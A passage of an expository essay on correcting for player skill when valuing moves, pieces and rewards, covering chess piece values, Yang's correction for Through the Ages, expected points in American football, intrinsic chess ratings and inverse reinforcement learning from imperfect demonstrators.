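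Logistic regression allows for some of this, since its curve flattens at both ends, but real results may flatten sooner. In his lecture notes *Value and Points Expectation* (University at Buffalo, 2025), the computer scientist Kenneth Regan plots results against engine evaluations for players rated about 2,000. The losing side still scores about 2.5% even in the worst positions, because opponents sometimes fail to win from winning positions. Odds of 97.5 to 2.5 correspond to a 636-point rating advantage, so in games like these no amount of extra material could appear to be worth more than that.

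A ceiling like this would hold down the queen's value in self-play without affecting the pawn's. A side that starts without its queen scores about 7% by Pav's self-play figures, but it would score 0.6% if the queen were worth 9.6 pawns at 93 points each. A few extra blunders by the side that is ahead would be enough to raise the score from 0.6% to 7%, and Pav had limited Stockfish to looking seven plies ahead. Players in human games often give up a queen for a rook and a bishop, or similar material. Those games are closer, so they can be used to estimate the queen's value without running into the ceiling.

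Pav doesn't discuss deliberate sacrifices, but they could be part of the selection effect. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* notes that players give up material for an attack or a better long-term position. The regression has no term for what they get in return, so it undervalues the missing piece. Players most often sacrifice pawns, especially in the opening, and the early human values fall furthest short for pawns. Adjusting for ratings doesn't correct this, because two equally strong players can still disagree about whether an attack is worth a pawn.

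I doubt that sacrifices explain the whole difference between the two kinds of data. For sacrifices alone to lower the value from 93 points to 23, about three quarters of early pawn leads would have to be fully compensated, which seems too many.

Playing games in which one side starts without its queen and the other without both rooks would help to separate these explanations. Neither player would have chosen to sacrifice the missing pieces, and neither side would start far ahead. The human values predict a nearly even game, with about 54% for the side that keeps its queen, while the self-play values predict 23% for that side. If the result were near 54%, the ceiling would be the likelier reason for the queen's low value. Until someone runs this experiment, the agreement between Pav's human values and the traditional ones is weaker evidence than it looks, because players who believe the traditional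 values use them to decide which trades to make.

### Whose value?

Even if the adjustment were perfect, the values would still depend on who was playing. In *Sliding-Scale Problems* (2018), Regan reports that between players rated about 2,000, a lead that an engine evaluates at one pawn gives an expected score of about 70%, the same as a 150-point rating advantage. Those 150 points are more than twice Pav's value for a pawn, perhaps because the engine judges the whole position. A player who has given up a pawn for a strong attack counts as a pawn down in Pav's regression but not in the engine's evaluation. Engines also differ in how they scale their evaluations, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

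The 150-point gap gives about 70% at every level, but Regan found that the pawn's effect grows with the players' skill. His curve for two equal players is roughly

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × lead in pawns)),

and a is higher for stronger players. At 2,000, a is about 0.85, which gives the 70%. If it were 0.4 for a pair of weaker players, the same pawn would give them only 60%, since more of their games would turn on later mistakes. Regan's own illustration is that an extra pawn matters little to a beginner, but that Magnus Carlsen's challenger for the world title might as well start thinking about the next game. The size of the effect is less clear than its direction. An earlier post, *depth of satisficing* (2015), described the curve as flattening "only a little" for lower-rated players.

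Very poor play changes the ratios between the pieces too. *Comments on piece values* repeated the engine regression with a version of Stockfish that searched ahead normally but evaluated positions at random. The resulting values put the pieces in the right order, but the queen was worth only 5.1 pawns. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) found that the piece values implied by AlphaZero's evaluations approached the conventional ones after about 128,000 training steps.

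Some values carry over between skill levels better than others. Park found that opening positions that favoured White among players rated below 1,500 also tended to favour White among players rated above 1,800. The rank correlation was only 0.40, but much of the disagreement came from noise in the estimates.

Pav's regression adjusts for the difference between the two players' ratings but not for how strong they both are, so it gives a knight the same value whether both players are rated 1,300 or 2,300. The 195 points are therefore an average over the Lichess players in the sample, and would probably be higher in a stronger pool. Pav acknowledges that absolute skill should matter, at least in lopsided positions, where a better player is more likely to recognise a winning advantage and use it.

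Regan has to make the same choice explicitly, because he models how players pick their moves and wants to convert engine evaluations into expected results, which depend on the level of play. Using the engine's level would judge people by an inhuman standard. Using the player's own level is circular when the aim is to estimate that level, and a fixed level such as 2,000 is arbitrary. AlphaZero avoids the problem by learning what results to expect from its own games, but an analyst who wants to know what a pawn is worth to human players has to choose a skill level for them.

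## Why skilled players' habits distort the record

Pav's regression counts every piece on the board. Most games have nothing so easy to count, and an analyst may only want to know whether one particular move or card is good. Yang's correction evaluates one move at a time, using who made the move, who won and how good the players are, but no information about the other moves.

Better players make a good move more often, so the games in which it appears tend to have better players. They also make other good moves in those games, and the move's win rate includes part of their effect. If better players happen to favour a bad move, its win rate will also look better than it should.

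### A game made of small contests

Yang derives the correction from a toy game made up of many small contests between two players. Winning contest n, or "making the move", adds cₙ to a player's chance of winning the game, and losing it subtracts cₙ. In an otherwise even game, the player who wins the contest therefore has a 50% + cₙ chance of winning the game. The analyst wants to find cₙ.

A player wins contest n with probability

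0.5 + w − w′,

where w is how hard the player goes for it and w′ is the same for the opponent. Each player's w is λₙ × s + b. Here s is the player's skill, λₙ is how strongly skill leads people to go for this contest, and b is a personal quirk unrelated to skill. Nobody is certain which contests are worth winning, so λₙ can be zero, if better players judge the contest no better than anyone else, or negative, if they judge it worse.

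Let σ be the standard deviation of skill. Among games in which a player won contest n, that player's chance of winning the game averages

P_cond = 0.5 + cₙ + 8λₙσ² × (sum of λₘcₘ over the other contests).

The last term is the distortion. Its 8 is the product of three factors of two. First, half of all players win a given contest, so looking only at the winners doubles any link between the contest and skill. Second, raising the chance of winning by one point also lowers the chance of losing by one point, so the difference between them changes by two points. Third, the skill gap between two random players has twice the variance of one player's skill.

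To estimate the distortion, compare the people involved. Players who won contest n are on average 2λₙσ² more skilled than the mean, and players who lost it are 2λₙσ² less skilled. If a random player from the winning group met a random player from the losing group, the first would win with probability

P_skill = 0.5 + 8λₙσ² × (sum of λₘcₘ over all contests).

The two sums differ only in contest n itself. Subtracting therefore leaves cₙ − 8λₙ²σ²cₙ, and dividing by what multiplies cₙ gives

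cₙ = (P_cond − P_skill) / (1 − 8ε²), with ε = λₙσ.

ε is the extra chance that a player one standard deviation above average has of winning the contest against an average opponent.

Winning this contest is part of what makes a player good, so P_skill includes a little of the value we are trying to measure. Subtracting P_skill removes that value, and the division restores it.

Suppose there are 30 contests, each worth one percentage point, and ε is 0.1 in all of them. A player one standard deviation above average then wins 60% of contests and 56% of games against an average opponent. Players who win any particular contest win 53.32% of their games, which makes the contest look worth more than three points. Subtracting P_skill, which is 52.40%, leaves 0.92 points, and dividing that by 0.92 gives the true value of one point.

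### The 100-game example

Yang's example of 100 games among A, B and C repeats the same five games 20 times. In each set of five, C makes the move three times and A and B once each, while the opponents who don't make it are B three times and A twice. P_skill averages over every pairing, weighted by how often each player appears:

| Made the move | Chance of beating A (2 in 5) | Chance of beating B (3 in 5) |
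|---|---|---|
| A (1 in 5) | 50% | 100% |
| B (1 in 5) | 0% | 50% |
| C (3 in 5) | 100% | 50% |

The weighted average is 64%, against the 60% that the move's users actually won.

The formula also needs ε, which the analyst can calculate from the same results as

(P_skill − 0.5) / √(8 × V),

where V is the average squared distance from 50% of one player's chance of beating another, over random pairs. Here V is 0.105 and ε is about 0.15. The corrected value is −0.04 / 0.81, or about −0.05, so the move turns an even game into one that the player wins 45% of the time.

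These numbers only illustrate the method. Two of the pairwise chances are 100%, while the derivation assumes that all chances stay fairly close to 50%. In a real sample of 100 games, the 60% would have a standard error of about five points, so a shortfall of four points could easily be due to chance.

### When good players prefer the wrong option

Now suppose that better players misjudge one of the 30 contests, so that its ε is −0.1. Winning it still helps by one point, but its winners are now mostly weaker players, who win only 48.68% of their games, while those who lose it win 51.32%. Anyone reading the record would conclude that the better players were right about the contest. P_skill for the contest's winners is 47.76%, which is again 0.92 points below their actual win rate, so the formula again gives one point.

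Yang simulated a similar case in which ten players learned, to varying degrees, from a "misguided expert" who was right about 29 contests and completely wrong about one. In the raw win rates, the misjudged contest looked far too bad and the others too good. The correction brought all the estimates closer to the true value of one point, and worked about equally well for ten players with random strategies.

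Learning from experts can perpetuate such a mistake. As Yang describes it, players copy the experts' bad move along with their good ones, become stronger, and then win games in which they play the bad move, which improves its record. Yang suspects that machines can pick up these habits too. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that did not start from human games, became stronger than AlphaGo Master, which had the same architecture but did start from them. This is weak evidence at best, because human data was not the only difference between the two programs.

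### Pyramids and the Library

*Through the Ages* allows up to four players, so Yang split each game into pairs. If only one of four players used a card, the game provided three comparisons, one with each of the others. The skill estimates came from TrueSkill, a rating system for games that involve luck.

Pyramids had a negative corrected value. The Library of Alexandria, from the same set of cards, had a positive one, although better players chose it no more often than weaker players did. *A Data-Driven Strategy Guide for Through the Ages* (2018), Yang's series of blog posts on the same game, offers a reason. Pyramids gives a player an extra action every turn, while the Library gives extra science. Extra science early in the game lets the player get the first new technologies sooner, and the gains then compound.

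The case against Pyramids is not conclusive. According to the guide, the early cards did not predict the winner in two-player games, so the evidence seems to come from games with three or four players. *Through The Ages* (2011), an earlier post on an independent blog, called Pyramids overrated and reported that players who built it finished last a third of the time, compared with the quarter expected by chance in a four-player game. But *What Changed* (2012), on the same blog, reports that the negative link had disappeared once the sample reached 100 games. That doesn't contradict Yang, who also found a raw win rate close to even. The blog didn't adjust for skill, and a card that good players favour should do better than even.

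Another explanation, suggested by one of the blog's readers, is that people might rush to finish Pyramids and neglect their farms and mines. If so, the card is fine but people use it badly. The toy model can't represent this because each of its contests has a fixed value, whatever the player does next. In a real game, the corrected figure is the card's value as these players use it.

Yang claims that the corrected values don't depend on how good the players are. To test this, Yang recalculated the values of the leader cards from the middle of the game using only games with above-average players, and they hardly changed. This is encouraging because taking one leader means giving up another, so the choices are far from independent. However, the games with above-average players make up half of the full set they were compared with, so some of the agreement is automatic.

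Park's chess study allowed a cleaner comparison because it used separate groups of games for players of different strengths. After correction for noise, a one-point advantage for an opening position in one group predicted an advantage of 0.74 to 0.94 points in another. The values of opening positions therefore seem to carry over between skill levels fairly well but not perfectly. Regan found that the value of an extra pawn grows with the players' strength, so it carries over less well.

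### What a single skill number misses

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of Yang's correction. Park's study is the closest later test of the idea behind it, and it suggests a weakness.

Yang's model allows players to have quirks, but it assumes that a quirk in one contest is unrelated to quirks in the others. A chess player who has studied an opening breaks this assumption, because the study affects both the choice of opening and the moves that follow. The correction would credit the opening with the benefit of the study.

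Park found signs that this may happen. In positions that the engine rated level but that reliably favoured one side in practice, players on the favoured side took about 2.5 seconds over their move, after adjustment for the time limit and the move number. Players on the other side took 4.2 seconds, and players in neutral positions from the same openings took 3.2. We would expect players who had prepared at home to reply quickly, but an easier position would also produce quick replies. Park also subtracted each account's general tendency to do better or worse than its rating predicts. This adjustment weakened the pattern by only about a fifth, but it can't remove an advantage that a player has in only one opening.

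Personal taste causes a smaller problem. Players who simply love a card are overrepresented among its users, and their overall results already include the card's effect. P_skill then removes more of the card's value than dividing by 1 − 8ε² restores, because ε covers only the preferences that come from skill. Within the toy model, this makes the estimate too small but can't change its sign.

Adjusting for skill does not remove the distortion for cards that players can build only when they are already winning. The guide found that every card from the last part of the game had a positive association with success, and attributed this to what it calls post-selection. A player builds an expensive late wonder because the game is going well. Two players with the same rating can be in very different positions by then, so the analyst would have to compare players who were equally well placed when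 they could have taken the card. This problem matters much less for Pyramids, because everyone starts from roughly the same position.

### Expected points in American football

Analysts of American football face the same distortion with teams. A drive is a series of plays by one team that ends when it scores or loses the ball. Expected points is the average result of the drive from a given situation, with 7 for a touchdown, 3 for a field goal and negative numbers when the other side scores. It is a value function, and analysts judge players by how much their plays raise it.

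Analysts who model expected points in American football usually want the value for an average team facing an average opponent, so they leave team quality out of the model. *Moving from Machine Learning to Statistics* (Brill, Yee and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model fitted this way to all plays describes a better-than-average team, because good teams run more of the plays and score more per drive. A good team here is one that the bookmakers' point spread makes the favourite by more than 3 points, and a bad team is an underdog by more than 3. Good teams run 32% of all plays and bad teams 26%, and good teams score 0.7 more points per drive.

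Every favourite plays an underdog, so the two groups play the same number of games. Teams also alternate possession, so they get roughly the same number of drives. Good teams must therefore run more plays because their drives last longer, by about 23% on these figures.

Suppose good teams average 2.35 points per drive and bad teams 1.65. If every drive counts equally, the average of the two groups is 2.00. If every play counts equally, and good teams run 32 plays for every 26 that bad teams run, the average is (32 × 2.35 + 26 × 1.65) / 58, or 2.04. The 0.04 error is small, but it is averaged over the whole field. Near the opponent's goal line, good teams run more of the plays and also score more from the same place, so the error there could be larger.

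One remedy is to include the point spread in the model and then set it to zero, which gives the prediction for two evenly matched teams. The spread adjusts for team strength as a rating adjusts for player strength in a chess regression. But including it leaves less data for each situation, and there are already about 700,000 combinations of field position, seconds left in the half and down (which of its four attempts to advance the ball a team is on). With the spread included, the machine-learning model that Brill and colleagues tested gave teams favoured by 8 points slightly higher expected points from some positions than teams favoured by 10. That makes no sense, and they attribute it to overfitting. They removed such oddities by adding artificial data from a simpler model, which made the predictions somewhat less accurate.

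The other remedy is to give every drive the same total weight, so each play in a ten-play drive gets a tenth of that weight. This keeps long drives by good teams from dominating the average. It balances the teams across the whole dataset but not within each situation, because good teams still reach the opponent's goal line more often. Brill and colleagues therefore use both remedies. In models that already included the spread, equal weighting reduced the typical prediction error by about 1%, from 2.618 points to 2.593.

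### Plays that share an outcome

A ten-play touchdown drive puts ten rows in the dataset, all marked "touchdown", but only one touchdown happened. If it came from a lucky catch, all ten rows reflect that luck. Brill and colleagues had 491,993 plays from 73,514 drives, or nearly seven per drive. An analyst who estimated only the average result and treated every play as independent would report a standard error about 2.6 times too small.

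The loss is smaller when the analyst wants to know how the result depends on the situation, because the ten plays come from ten different situations. *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability* (Brill, Yurko and Wyner, 2024) measures the loss with an invented game simple enough that the true chance of winning can be calculated at every moment. The ball starts in the middle of a tiny field and moves one yard left or right at random. Reaching an end scores a point, and whoever leads after 56 plays wins.

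One study simulated 4,101 football games, the number in a real dataset covering 16 years of professional play, and estimated the chance of winning from the results. The estimates were about as accurate as estimates from 56% as many independent plays would have been. With half as many games, the figure fell to 31%. Keeping only one random play per game made the plays independent but gave worse estimates than keeping them all.

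The usual methods also understated uncertainty. An analyst can estimate uncertainty by resampling the data many times and measuring how much the estimate varies. Intervals that should have contained the true chance of winning 90% of the time did so only 60% of the time when the resampling treated plays as independent. Resampling whole games raised this to 71%, and also resampling the plays within each game raised it to 76%. Brill, Yurko and Wyner reached 90% only by drawing 35% as many games as the data contained, which gave intervals 6.3 percentage points wide on average. They could find that setting only because they knew the true chances of winning, which are unknown in real football.

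Shared outcomes don't explain all overconfidence. In the expected-points study, sets of outcomes meant to include a drive's actual result 95% of the time did so only 83% to 86% of the time. Resampling fixed this, and it worked as well with single plays as with whole drives. Brill, Yee and colleagues concluded that the main mistake there was treating the fitted model as exact.

The same caution applies to *Through the Ages*. When one player in a four-player game uses a card and has a lucky game, all three comparisons with the other players favour the card, so they provide less evidence than three separate games would. Park checked for this problem in chess, where one game can pass through several of the positions under study. Keeping one position per game lowered the slope between the two groups of accounts from 0.69 to about 0.56. After correction for the extra noise, the slope was still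 about 1, so the pattern was not created by positions sharing a game's result.

### What the corrections need

Yang's method requires the identities of each game's players, because P_skill depends on how the same people do in other games. It therefore can't be used on anonymous records, including human feedback datasets that omit the raters' identities. The football correction requires less information, since every game has a point spread, but someone still had to judge the teams beforehand to set that spread.

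People also have to play repeatedly. Estimating each player's chance of beating every other player directly from the results takes many more games than the square of the number of players, so 30,000 games would be enough only for a group much smaller than 173 people. A rating system needs fewer games, provided that chains of common opponents link the players. The guide used each player's final rating for all of their games, which assumes that people didn't improve much between their first and last games.

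Yang's formula works when each move has a small effect and doesn't change what the other moves are worth. It wouldn't work for valuing a chess queen, which often decides the game. It also fails when skill strongly determines who makes the move, because the divisor reaches zero at an ε of about 0.35.

All of these methods need a known goal and a record of who achieved it. If someone builds Pyramids because they enjoy building wonders, the correction would wrongly count that as a mistake. Raters' comparisons of chatbot answers come with no final score, so P_cond can't be calculated, and any estimate of the rater's skill has to come from the choices themselves.

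## The view that skill and reward can be estimated together

An analyst who knows what every option is worth can infer a person's skill from their choices. When the goal is to infer reward, the analyst knows neither the person's skill nor the worth of the options, and has to estimate both from the same choices. In chess, researchers can first study the easier problem of estimating skill alone, because an engine's evaluations can stand in for the true value of each move.

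### Skill when the values are known

Game results are a slow way to measure a chess player's skill. A player can play badly and still win because the opponent blundered. *Psychometric Modeling of Decision Making Via Game Play* (Regan and Biswas) adds that a professional who plays only 50 games in a year may make 1,500 significant move decisions. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, therefore estimate skill from moves alone. They ran Rybka 3, the strongest engine of its time, on more than 6,000 games and recorded its evaluations of up to 50 legal moves in each position. From each position, their model uses only those evaluations and the move the player chose.

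Let δᵢ be how much worse move i is than the best move, in pawns. Players give away more when one side is already ahead, so Regan and Haworth shrink differences that are far from equality. Losing half a pawn counts as ln(1.5), or 0.41, in a level position, but only as ln(3/2.5), or 0.18, for a player who was two pawns ahead. The probability of each move is then a power of p₀, the probability of the best one:

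pᵢ = p₀^aᵢ, where aᵢ = exp((δᵢ/s)^c),

and p₀ takes whatever value makes the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter s, which they call sensitivity, measures how large a difference has to be before the player notices it, so a lower s means a better player. The parameter c measures how firmly the player avoids clearly inferior moves, so a higher c is better. Regan and Haworth call c "consistency", but it is not the β of the softmax formula.

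Suppose a level position has only two legal moves, one of them half a pawn worse. The values of s and c that fit players rated 2,700 give an exponent of about 10, so the player finds the better move 83% of the time. The values for players rated 1,600 give an exponent of about 4.3, so the player finds it 74% of the time.

Softmax would make each probability a multiple of p₀ instead of a power. In *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds*, Regan (2025) remarks that softmax is everywhere in AI "but does not work for chess". The two formulas differ most in how the other available moves affect a move's probability. If the position above had a second move exactly as good as the best one, softmax would lower the 2,700 player's chance of choosing the bad move from 17% to 9%, while the power formula would lower it to 0.1%. The power formula therefore violates one of the conditions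 that Pitis used to justify softmax, that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available.

To find s and c at each level, Regan and Haworth collected games in which both players had ratings close to the same round number. They skipped the first eight moves and any position in which one side was more than three pawns ahead. These are some of the results for 2006 to 2009:

| Rating | s | c | Chose the engine's first move | Average loss per move (scaled pawns) |
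|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,700 | 0.080 | 0.513 | 56.3% | 0.056 |
| 2,400 | 0.100 | 0.492 | 51.8% | 0.074 |
| 2,000 | 0.143 | 0.464 | 46.1% | 0.115 |
| 1,600 | 0.168 | 0.436 | 42.9% | 0.137 |

The relationship is fairly smooth, though players rated 1,800 were estimated to play slightly better than those rated 1,900. At each rating, the value of s was nearly the same for games from the 1970s as for later games, so Regan and Haworth conclude that ratings had hardly inflated in thirty years.

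Regan and Biswas turn the two parameters into a rating. They fit s and c to a player's moves, calculate the average loss that those values predict on a fixed set of reference positions, and apply the rule

rating = 3,475 − 13,896 × predicted loss.

Because the rule uses the same reference positions for everyone, a player who happened to face difficult positions doesn't get a lower rating for it. The rule was tested on the world championship matches from 1972 to 2012, which had not been used to fit it. The players' official ratings averaged 2,741, and the ratings from their moves averaged 2,739.

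The method is much less precise for one player in one match. From Vladimir Kramnik's 274 usable moves in the 2008 match, it estimated a rating of 2,534, with an interval from 2,246 to 2,821. His official rating was 2,772. With about 700 moves, the interval narrows to roughly 170 points either way, which is still too wide to distinguish a strong grandmaster from a world champion.

The values are also less certain than the method assumes. Regan and Haworth estimate that Rybka, at the search depth they used, played at a level of about 2,650 to 2,700. The method would have penalized a world champion for seeing further than the engine.

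### When the reward is unknown too

Without an engine, the analyst has to infer the values. Softmax probabilities depend only on β × reward, so doubling β and halving every reward leaves the predictions unchanged. No amount of data from one person can therefore separate β from the scale of the rewards.

An analyst can learn a little more from several people who share a reward, because their choices show their relative skill. Suppose one rater prefers answer A to answer B with log-odds of 2 (88% of the time) and another does so with log-odds of 0.5 (62%). If they share the same reward, the first rater's β must be four times the second's. The analyst still can't tell whether the two β values are 2 and 0.5 or 20 and 5.

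The assumption of a shared reward can also be tested. If both raters have the same reward and each has a fixed β, the first rater's log-odds should be four times the second's on every pair. A ratio of 4 on one pair and 1 on another would show that at least one of these assumptions is false.

The missing scale often doesn't matter, because multiplying all the rewards by a positive number changes neither the best action nor the ratios between differences in reward. The scale does matter when developers weigh reward against something with its own units, such as the penalty in RLHF for straying from the earlier model.

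More seriously, reversing the sign of every reward and every β also leaves the choices unchanged. Analysts usually rule this out by requiring β to be at least zero, which assumes that nobody does worse than chance.

*Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020) uses Bayes' rule to infer one person's reward and skill. A robot watches the person and updates its probabilities over pairs of reward weights and skill levels. The skill level β is a temperature here, so a higher value means more random behaviour. In one version, the robot considers a fixed list of candidate rewards. If no two candidates are multiples of each other, the data can favour one of them and a matching skill level, but the list sets the reward's scale. In the other version, the weights can take any value up to a maximum, and halving both the weights and the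 temperature fits the data equally well.

Carreno-Medrano and colleagues define expertise relative to the person's own objective, so someone who reliably pursues the wrong thing counts as an expert. An analyst who wants to know what is worth pursuing also needs to allow for people having the wrong objective.

### Giving each demonstrator a bias

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) presents IRLEED, a method that estimates skill and reward together from the example behaviour of several demonstrators, who may be people or programs. In its model, the true reward is a weighted sum of features, θ·f, and demonstrator i acts on a distorted version, (θ + εᵢ)·f, with precision βᵢ. The bias εᵢ represents what the demonstrator gets wrong about the goal, and βᵢ represents how reliably they pursue the goal as they see it.

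When actions have predictable results, the probability that demonstrator i follows a trajectory τ (a whole sequence of situations and actions) is

P(τ | θ, εᵢ, βᵢ) ∝ exp(βᵢ (θ + εᵢ)·f(τ)).

This is the maximum-entropy model that Ziebart and colleagues fitted to taxi drivers, with two extra parameters for each person. The method chooses all the parameters together to maximise the log-likelihood

L = Σᵢ Σ_τ log P(τ | θ, εᵢ, βᵢ),

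where the inner sum runs over the trajectories of demonstrator i. Let gᵢ be that demonstrator's average feature counts minus the counts that the current model predicts for them. The three gradients are

∂L/∂θ = Σᵢ βᵢ gᵢ,

∂L/∂εᵢ = βᵢ gᵢ,

∂L/∂βᵢ = (θ + εᵢ)·gᵢ.

Suppose one taxi driver has precision β = 2 and drives 3 more motorway miles than the model predicts, while another has β = 0.5 and drives 4 fewer. The gradient for the shared weight on motorway is 2 × 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 4. The algorithm therefore raises that weight, even though the two drivers together drive fewer motorway miles than predicted, because the driver with the higher precision has more influence. It also raises the first driver's own bias towards motorway and lowers the second's.

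The last gradient adjusts the precision, β, by comparing the driver's real routes with the model's routes, both scored by the reward as that driver sees it. The algorithm raises β if the real routes score better, because the modeled driver is then too careless, and lowers β if the model's routes score better.

Beliaev and Pedarsani contrast this with ordinary maximum-entropy IRL, which treats all the data as coming from one expert. They prove that, because that method matches average feature counts, its policy earns exactly the demonstrators' average reward if each demonstrator supplies the same number of trajectories.

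The result applies to the fitted policy, including its randomness. If the demonstrators' only fault is noise and they all have the same β, the fitted reward is a multiple of the true one, and a planner who fully optimised it would do better than any of them. It is therefore less important to allow for noise, and more important to allow for bias, than the result suggests.

### How well IRLEED works

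The first experiment used a gridworld, a small simulated map on which an agent moves from square to square. Beliaev and Pedarsani tried 121 combinations of precision and bias, each with five simulated demonstrators, and repeated each one 100 times. IRLEED's policies earned 30.3% more on average than those of ordinary IRL. The advantage was largest when the demonstrators were precise but biased. In one such case, the demonstrators visited one corner too often, and ordinary IRL overrated that corner, but IRLEED did not.

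The second experiment included Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft-landing task, with three artificial demonstrators. The table shows each method's average score, as a multiple of the best demonstrator's score, when the method learned only from recorded behaviour. The standard method here is inverse soft-Q learning, a modern form of IRL. ILEED is an earlier method that estimates skill but not bias.

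| Demonstrators | Standard IRL | ILEED | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy and biased | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.34 |
| Noisy | 1.05 | 1.06 | 1.18 |
| Biased | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| Neither | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.98 |

IRLEED beat the best demonstrator whenever the data had faults, but not when the data were clean. It did not fully make up for bad data. With noisy and biased demonstrators it scored about 229, which is 1.34 times the best demonstrator's 171, but with clean demonstrators it scored about 271.

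Standard IRL also did better than we might expect from the theory. It reached 0.81 on this scale, while the noisy and biased demonstrators averaged 0.46.

In both experiments, the artificial demonstrators erred in roughly the way that IRLEED assumes. The only test with human data used two Atari games. Beliaev and Pedarsani combined recordings of a trained program with recordings of skilled human players, and IRLEED's average score was 17% higher than standard IRL's. In Space Invaders, IRLEED scored 910 and standard IRL scored 755.

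This test provides little evidence about estimating human skill, because the humans were the better players. Their recordings averaged 1,801 points in Space Invaders, compared with the program's 1,285. The human recordings were hard to learn from because they came from screenshots of web browsers, with different colours and a different frame rate. IRLEED seems to have handled a mismatch between two sources of data, which is useful, but neither βᵢ nor εᵢ can have represented skill here.

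### Errors that everyone shares

Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true reward is only one of many that maximise the likelihood, so they can't guarantee that IRLEED will find it. The model contains the shared reward θ and each demonstrator's bias εᵢ only as the sum θ + εᵢ. If we add any constant vector to θ and subtract it from every εᵢ, the sums and the fit stay the same. An error common to all the demonstrators is therefore indistinguishable from part of the true reward.

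The gradients show the same problem. The gradient for θ is the sum of the gradients for the biases, so once the model matches every demonstrator, fitting the data no longer changes the shared reward. How the algorithm splits the reward between θ and the biases depends on their starting values, their learning rates and any other penalties. Beliaev and Pedarsani note that the likelihood allows a shared reward of zero with a completely separate reward for each person.

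If the biases are unconstrained, the data also can't determine the demonstrators' relative precision. With three features and five demonstrators, unlimited data would determine 15 numbers, one for each demonstrator and feature, but the model has 23 unknowns: three shared weights, 15 biases and five precisions. Doubling a demonstrator's βᵢ has no effect on their predicted choices if their bias also changes so that θ + εᵢ is halved. The ratio of 4 in the two-rater example depended on assuming that neither rater was biased.

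To get an answer anyway, the practical version of IRLEED penalises large biases. Suppose the true value of length is zero, but three equally precise raters act as if an extra 100 words were worth 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. A penalty on the squares of the biases is smallest when they average zero, so the fitted value of length is 0.4 and the raters' fitted biases are −0.1, 0 and 0.1. Using this penalty amounts to assuming that people are right on average. Adding people makes that assumption safer only if their biases are independent. The biases in the gridworld experiment were independent, and the average of five had a standard deviation 45% as large as that of a single demonstrator's bias.

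A common mistake can still be detectable if more skilled people make it less often. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) assume that each demonstrator's record mixes good behaviour with a single kind of bad behaviour. Demonstrators differ only in their share of good behaviour, which measures their skill. The method trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each action. Actions typical of some demonstrators but not others help separate the two kinds of behaviour. The method then alternates between using the estimated skills to label actions as good or bad and re-estimating each demonstrator's skill as the share of their actions labelled good.

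The method can reverse good and bad, because swapping the labels and replacing each skill level with its opposite explains the data equally well. Pan and colleagues resolve this by asking an expert to check a few actions. They used five, and found that checking only one worked about as well.

With six demonstrators whose share of good actions ranged from 10% to 90%, the method labelled at least 99.9% of actions correctly from the recordings alone. When the shares ranged only from 5% to 15%, 43% to 79% of the actions it labelled good were actually good. Further training, in which the learning agent tried out actions itself, raised this figure to between 88% and 99.9%.

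These tests favoured the method. Pan and colleagues built the data by mixing the actions of two trained programs, one good and one poor, exactly as the model assumes. They also supplied the second stage with the overall share of good actions, which an analyst would rarely know. The method restarts whenever the estimated skill levels are nearly equal, so it can't produce the result that the demonstrators are equally skilled. It would also fail to detect a mistake that the best and worst demonstrators make equally often.

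### Bounds on how bad each demonstrator is

IRLEED must select a single reward, even though many fit the demonstrations. Another line of research keeps all of them and studies how additional demonstrators narrow the set. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) considers a designer who observes one optimal expert and several weaker ones, as a racing team might observe professional drivers and trainees. The designer also knows an upper bound on how much value each weaker expert loses compared with the optimal one.

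In their simplest example, the optimal expert chooses action 1 and a weaker expert chooses action 2, and they behave identically afterwards. The optimal expert's choice shows that action 1 is worth at least as much as action 2. If the weaker expert loses at most 0.1, action 1 is also worth at most 0.1 more. With rewards between 0 and 1, the first condition leaves half of all possible pairs of rewards, and the second reduces that to 9.5%. The weaker expert's choice helps show how much the two rewards differ, which an expert who never takes action 2 can't do.

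The same reasoning applies to long sequences of actions. If a trainee loses at most 1 second per lap and takes a certain line through ten corners, that line loses at most 0.1 seconds per corner on average. Weaker experts are therefore most informative when they lose little overall but often do something that the optimal expert never does. A trainee who copies the professional adds no information, and neither does one whose bound on lost time is so loose that any reward satisfies it.

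Poiani and colleagues prove that learning from several experts needs at least as much data as learning from a single expert, and can need much more if the weaker experts behave unpredictably. The designer must also know which expert is optimal and have correct bounds for the others.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) infer rewards without needing an optimal expert. For each demonstrator, they find all the rewards under which that person falls short of the optimum by no more than a stated amount. They then keep only the rewards that meet this limit for every demonstrator. They prove that this can recover the right set of rewards even if nobody is close to optimal, provided that the demonstrators' strengths cover enough of the task.

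Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcut portals, where each demonstrator knew one portal and ignored the rest. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the recovered reward. Going from one demonstrator to 20 reduced this error from 0.389 to 0.043 for their method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 for maximum-entropy IRL.

Of the 20 demonstrators, 19 ignore any given portal, so a method that fits how often demonstrators do things will learn to ignore the portals too. Under a bound, by contrast, the reward has to make each demonstrator's behaviour nearly optimal, no matter what the other 19 do.

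A second test used a small language model and five demonstrators who each knew how to use one arithmetic tool. The learned scores ranked a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time, compared with 32% for maximum-entropy IRL. This is limited evidence against IRLEED, since in the grid test the maximum-entropy method gave everyone the same β and estimated no biases.

Kim and colleagues also needed a way to choose among the remaining rewards, because a reward that is the same everywhere makes all behaviour equally good and so satisfies every bound. They chose the reward that best separated the demonstrators from a deliberately poor policy.

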